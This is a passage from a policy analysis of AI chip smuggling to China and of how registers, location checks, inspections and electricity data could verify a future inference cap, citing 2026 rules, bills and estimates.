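The rule targets renting with the license threshold of about 760 H100e described earlier. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster. Data centers that already exceed the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. Services that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

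Suppliers reacted at once. Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. If this lasts, smugglers will have far fewer new chips to divert through the route used in most of the known cases.

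But the rule also encourages smuggling. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to buy smuggled ones, and the Malaysian data center has chips it no longer needs. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s have been offered for sale, and that a company called GPU Mart attributes a surge in B300 sales to the rule. If these are single chips, 4,000 of them would equal about 10,000 H100e, or roughly one week of smuggling at the 2025 rate.

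Some of these chips will end up outside China. An operator in Malaysia can sell to a lawful buyer elsewhere, and a Shenzhen vendor said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. Over the next few months, the flow could rise as used hardware comes onto the market. It should then fall if the five countries do receive fewer new chips.

Smugglers could adapt by buying elsewhere. One order in the Supermicro case allegedly went through Japan, which is not one of the five countries. The rule also does not require a license for sales within the United States, so a smuggler can still buy servers there and export them under a false label. Smugglers might also exploit the exemption for American companies, though an American parent company has more to lose than a shell company does.

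The rule is provisional. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it. Congress also has two relevant bills pending. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over chip rentals, which the November rule controls only indirectly, through its controls on chips sent to data centers. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment and would affect Huawei's chip production more than smuggling.

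### Licensed chips that China did not let in

Legal sales were the largest potential source of AI chips for China in 2026, but Beijing blocked most of them. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies and allowed each to buy up to 100,000 chips, or a million in total, according to AsiaOne and the Chinese technology site 快科技's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by early November.

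Chinese officials were slow to approve imports because they wanted companies to rely less on American technology. In July 2026, The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. ByteDance and Tencent each received a first delivery of about 10,000 H200s in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

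Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia's reported sales seem too low to account for that many. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, after less than $890 million in the quarter before. At $30,000 per chip, those sales would cover at most 110,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. The Hong Kong figure may be too high, or many of the chips may not have counted as licensed sales in those quarters.

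If the stockpile is real, Beijing could increase China's computing power by 600,000 H100e by letting the chips into the country. That is nearly as much as smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025 combined. The added supply would also reduce demand for smuggled chips, at least for work an H200 can do well. However, the increase would happen only once, because Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed chips and has no plans to resume.

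ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, which exporters can legally sell to China. Those orders are worth over $35 billion, about three times the value of suspicious server imports in 2026. If the cards arrive and work well for inference, they could lower gray-market prices more than enforcement would raise them.

China's restrictions have also created a new kind of unregistered chip. Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had moved small quantities of H200s into the mainland by indirect routes. The United States may have licensed their export, but the intermediaries evaded Chinese customs limits to bring them in. Unlike most buyers of ordinary smuggled chips, the owners of these H200s have a reason to hide them from Beijing.

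### A forecast that misjudged Beijing

Early in 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the median is 800,000 H100e. He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of this computing power.

| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Evidence so far (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | about 40,000 in mainland China |
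| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | below about 870,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | 120,000 | about 430,000 from suspicious imports alone |

Grunewald's H200 forecast was too high by a factor of about 12. If 600,000 of the chips are in Hong Kong, he was close about how many would leave the factory but wrongly expected China to let them in.

The smuggling forecast was too low, probably by a factor of three or more. The two errors are likely connected, because if half a million H200s had arrived legally, Chinese companies would have had less reason to pay triple the previous year's price for a gray-market H200 server.

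The forecast for the total may still be right. Adding the H200s and suspicious imports to Huawei's production gives about 670,000 H100e if Huawei made as much as Grunewald expected, or 1.3 million if it reached the upper limit in the table. Both are within his range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. Smuggled chips would make up between a third and two-thirds of the total, compared with less than 15% in the forecast. Limiting one source seems to change where China gets its chips more than how much computing power it gets.

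### How much stricter enforcement could achieve

Rhodium Group models two directions for US policy. It measures the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 times by 2030, or to 3 times if China greatly expands its own chip production. In the second scenario, the United States enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, which raises the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap reaches 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 times if production grows quickly.

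Doubling the gap means halving China's available computing power, and most of that reduction must come from cutting off rented chips. At the end of 2025, median estimates put smuggled chips at about 22% of the computing power inside China or rented abroad. Removing all of them would have widened the gap from 6 times to only about 7.7 times. Enforcement would do less than that, because it stops new arrivals but leaves existing chips in place. By contrast, a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day.

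Over a longer period, China's own factories matter more than smuggling. Under strict enforcement, the 2030 gap is more than three times as large if Chinese production grows slowly as it is if production grows fast. With fast growth, strict enforcement leaves the gap at 5 times, the same as a deal with slow growth. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts of influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either.

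### How a cap would change the smuggled share

World chip sales are growing so fast that smuggled chips will lose importance unless the flow grows too. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock will grow from about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 135 million at the end of 2027 and 341 million at the end of 2028.

The table starts with the earlier rough estimate of 1.09 million smuggled H100e at the end of 2026. It compares a stock that stops growing with one that gains 480,000 H100e a year. The last two columns use the growing stock but assume that a cap takes effect at the end of 2026.

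| End of year | No cap, smuggling stops | No cap, smuggling continues | World stock frozen | Inference capped at a tenth of the frozen stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 2027 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 30% |
| 2028 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.9% | 39% |

(The last column compares the smuggled chips with the permitted amount of inference.)

Without a cap, smugglers would have to bring in about 1.7 million H100e in 2027, more than three times the 2025 median, to keep their 2.1% share. If the world's stock were frozen, smuggling at the 2025 rate would nearly double that share in two years. Smuggled chips could run half as much inference as the tightest cap permits after about 14 months at the high end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, or after a little over three years at the median rate.

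An inference cap could sharply slow legal chip sales even without a limit on production, because companies would have little reason to keep buying chips they weren't allowed to run. The world's stock might still grow, since the cap would limit how people use chips and not how many they own.

A worldwide cap would also make unregistered chips more valuable. In 2026, a shortage of legal chips in China raised prices there to several times the US level. A cap would create a similar shortage in every country that enforced it, so smugglers could find customers far beyond China. Chips might not need to cross a border to go unregistered, since a company could hide some of its own before registering the rest.

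A cap on inference could give smugglers a new supply of chips. If governments limited inference to a tenth of the chip stock at the end of 2026, legal chips equal to up to 48 million H100 equivalents would be idle or used only for training. Diverting 1% of them would supply as much computing power as a year of smuggling at the 2025 rate.

Other parts of an agreement could slow smuggling. Limits on chip production would leave smugglers with fewer new chips, and inspectors might notice if hardware disappeared from monitored data centers. China's cooperation would matter most. If Beijing joined a cap and punished buyers and sellers, many companies might decide the chips weren't worth the risk. The remaining buyers would be those who valued hidden computing power most, and they are the ones a cap on AI research would most need to stop.

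## Whether a register or location check would find the chips

A register could cover most new AI chips within a year or two, because governments and chipmakers can make enrollment a condition of sale. It would find few of the smuggled chips already in China unless the Chinese government looked for them. About half of those chips will probably still work in the early 2030s, so a register that starts with new hardware would miss many working chips for years.

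Sales records can show that a chip exists, and location checks can show roughly where it is. Usually only an inspection or the operator's own customer records will show who uses it.

### Sales records and inspections

Each chip has a serial number, and chipmakers and server makers know what they sold to whom. Combining their records into a register would cost little, but the records are reliable only up to the first false declaration. A chip sold abroad may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that each sale is an opportunity to divert the chip. If a chip was smuggled, the last buyer on record is probably a pass-through company.

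A register of serial numbers would still improve today's estimates. If participating countries required every owner to report the numbers of its chips, the unreported numbers would belong to chips that someone had smuggled, scrapped, stored or failed to declare. The list of unreported numbers would not show where those chips were, but it would set an upper limit on the number of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI can only narrow to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e.

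On-site inspection gives the best evidence about the servers an inspector sees running. Inspectors often need to check only a random sample. If a tenth of the servers on a purchase list are missing or fake, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one in a hundred is, inspectors have to check about 300 for the same chance. Inspections mainly require staff, and BIS has had only a handful of officers for all of Asia. Visits can also fail, as when defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly deceived inspectors.

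An audit of a buyer's whole inventory compares all the chips the company bought with all the chips it can show. Nvidia used this comparison to find that Megaspeed was about 50,000 chips short. A visit to any single building would not have revealed that gap. Such an audit takes longer and needs access to every site, and it can't show where missing chips went. C4ADS recommends more checks on users after the sale, which would require cooperation between BIS and governments in the region.

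### CSET's comparison of location checks

CSET published the most detailed public comparison of these methods in October 2026. Feldgoise and his co-authors, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, looked at five kinds of check:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management software;
- geolocation, which can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the travel time of signals.

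They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

Signal timing, or ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond must have come from within 100 kilometers. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur and the server is nearby. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, so a reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen. A slow reply is harder to interpret because network congestion also causes delays.

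*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, estimates that setting up signal timing and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. CSET compared signal timing with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar. One likely reason is that the same servers can check a thousand chips or a million, while inspectors have to travel to every site. CSET recommends signal timing supplemented by a small number of inspections, which would be most useful for following up on suspicious results.

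CSET estimates that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, or Hong Kong from Shenzhen. If the 600,000 licensed H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong moved across the border, signal timing might not reveal it.

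A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is strongest for chips that are rented out from a permitted place and weaker for smuggled chips, because their location is itself the violation.

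CSET's cost comparison counts the diverted chips that a check would detect, not those that would be recovered. A chip that stops replying, or replies from the wrong place, gives investigators a lead. Feldgoise expects these leads to help BIS investigate smugglers and write better-targeted rules. He also expects the checks to make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

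### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already estimate which country or region a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that helps data center operators monitor the health of their chips. It is free, and the operator installs a small program on each server.

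The software also performs attestation, a test of whether a chip is genuine and unaltered. The chip measures its own configuration and signs the result with a digital certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's servers compare the result with the expected values, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips.

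Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 326,000 of the 466,000 smuggled chips (about 70%) are older than Blackwell. These chips could not provide this signed proof even if their owners wanted them to, and the A100s among them can't run the software at all.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software so far monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and less than 3% of the GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse.

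The requirement could work well against diversion by a large cloud company. If tens of thousands of a customer's new chips never reported, Nvidia would know within weeks instead of waiting for an audit. Honest buyers also have a reason to cooperate. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company that sells in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the software if that helped its customers get export approval.

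But the software reports only on servers whose operators install it, and buyers of smuggled chips in Shenzhen have no reason to install it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks on advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges, by 42 votes to 0 according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

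The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted a chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four options:

- periodic audits at the buyer's site;
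- certification by an American company that it still controls the chips;
- signal timing;
- another method that the Commerce Department chooses.

The effect depends heavily on which option the department picks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the act requires only one option and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, though she thinks they should be. CSET's results also support choosing carefully, since only two of the methods it reviewed passed its tests. A June 2026 version of the bill, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would start with an assessment of possible methods, which could lead to a better choice but could also take time.

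The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement less than three weeks later makes it hard to argue that location checks can't be done.

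Under the Act, chip companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. That is enough for finding smugglers, but even a well-run program would not give the government a register. The enforcer of an inference cap would need the full list, including the chips that are where they should be.

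The Act also does little about chips that have already left. If it becomes law this month and the department takes the full year, smugglers could bring in another 480,000 H100e at the 2025 rate before the requirement starts. The wording on transfers within a foreign country might cover a resale in Beijing, but US officials could not enforce it there.

### How long the existing stock will last

Smuggled chips could leave the stock because they break or become obsolete. Repair shops in China say a chip runs for two to five years before it needs repair. How fast the stock shrinks then depends on how many broken chips the shops can't fix, and there is no good data on that. The table shows how much of the 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025 would remain under three assumptions.

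| Years between failures | Share beyond repair | Yearly loss | Left at end of 2028 | Left at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a quarter | 5% | 570,000 | 510,000 |
| 3 | a third | 11% | 470,000 | 380,000 |
| 2 | half | 25% | 310,000 | 190,000 |

In the middle case, half the stock still works in early 2032, but in the worst case half is gone by late 2028. Salvaged parts would slow the decline, and heavy use would speed it up.

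Chips probably become obsolete more slowly than US replacement rates suggest, because US companies replace chips to save electricity and space. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and servers with A100s were still selling in China for triple their earlier price in June 2026. The B200s that smugglers brought in during 2025 will reach the same age in 2031.

Older chips will become less useful if leading models keep growing. One copy of Kimi K3 already needs at least three H100 servers. But an inference cap would make newer chips scarce and older ones more valuable, and better software would let the older ones do more work. A government planning a cap for 2028 should therefore expect most of the smuggled computing power of 2025 to still be usable, along with any that arrives in the meantime.

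### What electricity use can reveal

Chips that never report their location still use electricity and give off heat. The table estimates the power a hidden cluster would draw, including cooling and networking.

| Size of cluster | If it uses H100s | If it uses B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 27 kilowatts | 15 kilowatts |
| 1,000 H100e | 1.7 megawatts | 0.9 megawatts |
| 10,000 H100e | 17 megawatts | 9 megawatts |
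| 100,000 H100e | 170 megawatts | 90 megawatts |

A site with 100,000 H100e needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, so foreign governments would very likely notice it. A site with 10,000 H100e uses as much power as a large factory. The local utility would certainly know about it, but an outsider might not realize what it was. A site with 1,000 H100e could pass for an ordinary office building or a small data center.

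Research on verifying AI agreements has focused on projects that use thousands of high-end chips, which fits the figures in the table. A reasonable guess is that outsiders would probably notice a hidden cluster somewhere above 10,000 H100e. A government searching its own territory might find one as small as about 1,000 H100e. Both sizes are far above the 16 H100e at which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring.

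These limits matter because inference can be spread across many small sites. The roughly 350,000 H100e of usable smuggled chips could be split among 350 sites of 1,000 H100e each. A site of that size with B200s could run about 500 agents on a model as large as Kimi K3, or about 10,000 on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Electricity data costs a government little, because utilities already meter their customers. But it can't be used to tell smuggled Nvidia chips from Huawei's, or AI from other computing. The smuggled chips also wouldn't show up in national statistics, since all of them together would use only about 0.03% of China's generating capacity.

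### If China stays outside a cap

If the United States and its allies adopted an inference cap without China, they would have no way to search for chips there. Chinese owners would also be unlikely to register their chips or accept location checks voluntarily. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and a remote shutdown feature (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia worries that tracking will make foreign customers in general trust it less, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

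The allies would still get a better count of the missing chips from unreported serial numbers, and they could find the largest sites in satellite images, but neither would bring the chips under the cap.

Finding the smuggled chips would also solve only part of the problem, since they probably make up about a third of the computing power inside China. A register would therefore help mainly by slowing the growth of the uncapped stock. If location checks cut the flow from 480,000 to 240,000 H100e a year, two years of checks would keep out about as much computing power as smugglers brought in during 2025.

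Registering the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would have a larger and faster effect. These chips total roughly 1 million H100e and are in countries where the United States has influence over the operators. Signal timing could confirm that the chips are still there, and customer records could show who is using them. The capped countries could then count that use toward a limit or end it.

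### If China joins

If China is part of the agreement, finding smuggled chips there would depend mostly on owners declaring them. The Chinese government could order companies to report every AI chip they own, however they got it. Most owners have broken no Chinese law, so the government could let them keep their chips if they register them. The exception is the H200s that intermediaries smuggled past Chinese customs, whose owners might want an amnesty before registering.

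The government would also have good leads if owners didn't come forward. Dealers have advertised on China's main social media apps, about a dozen repair shops have handled many of the chips, lenders have accepted servers as collateral, and utilities know which buildings use unusual amounts of power. If the average owner has 300 chips, the median estimate of 466,000 chips means about 1,600 owners. A government that already inspects companies for taxes and safety could manage that many, though the smallest owners would be hard to find.

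A good search would greatly reduce the problem. If governments capped inference at a tenth of the world's capacity at the end of 2026, smuggled chips would equal about 21% of the permitted amount, as estimated earlier. If owners declared 70% of them, the hidden remainder would equal about 6%, and if they declared 90%, about 2%.

The United States would then have to decide whether to believe the result, and current estimates are too imprecise to check it. If China had declared either 400,000 or 1.5 million smuggled H100e at the end of 2025, the figure would have been well within Epoch AI's range. The United States could not have used that range to tell an honest count of 400,000 from one that left out a million. A government that wanted a secret reserve of computing power might well choose smuggled chips, because export records place them in other countries.

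Serial numbers would make the declaration easier to test. Nvidia and the server makers could list the chips they sold to companies later accused of diversion, and inspectors could compare that list with China's declaration. Any listed chip missing from the declaration would need an explanation, such as proof that the owner had scrapped it.

Random inspections could show how complete the declaration is. If inspectors found 1,000 smuggled chips without using the declaration as a guide, and 850 of them were on it, the declaration would cover about 85% of the total. A declaration of 800,000 chips would then imply about 940,000 in total, 140,000 of them undeclared. The true number would probably be higher, because owners are most likely to declare the chips that are easy for inspectors to find.
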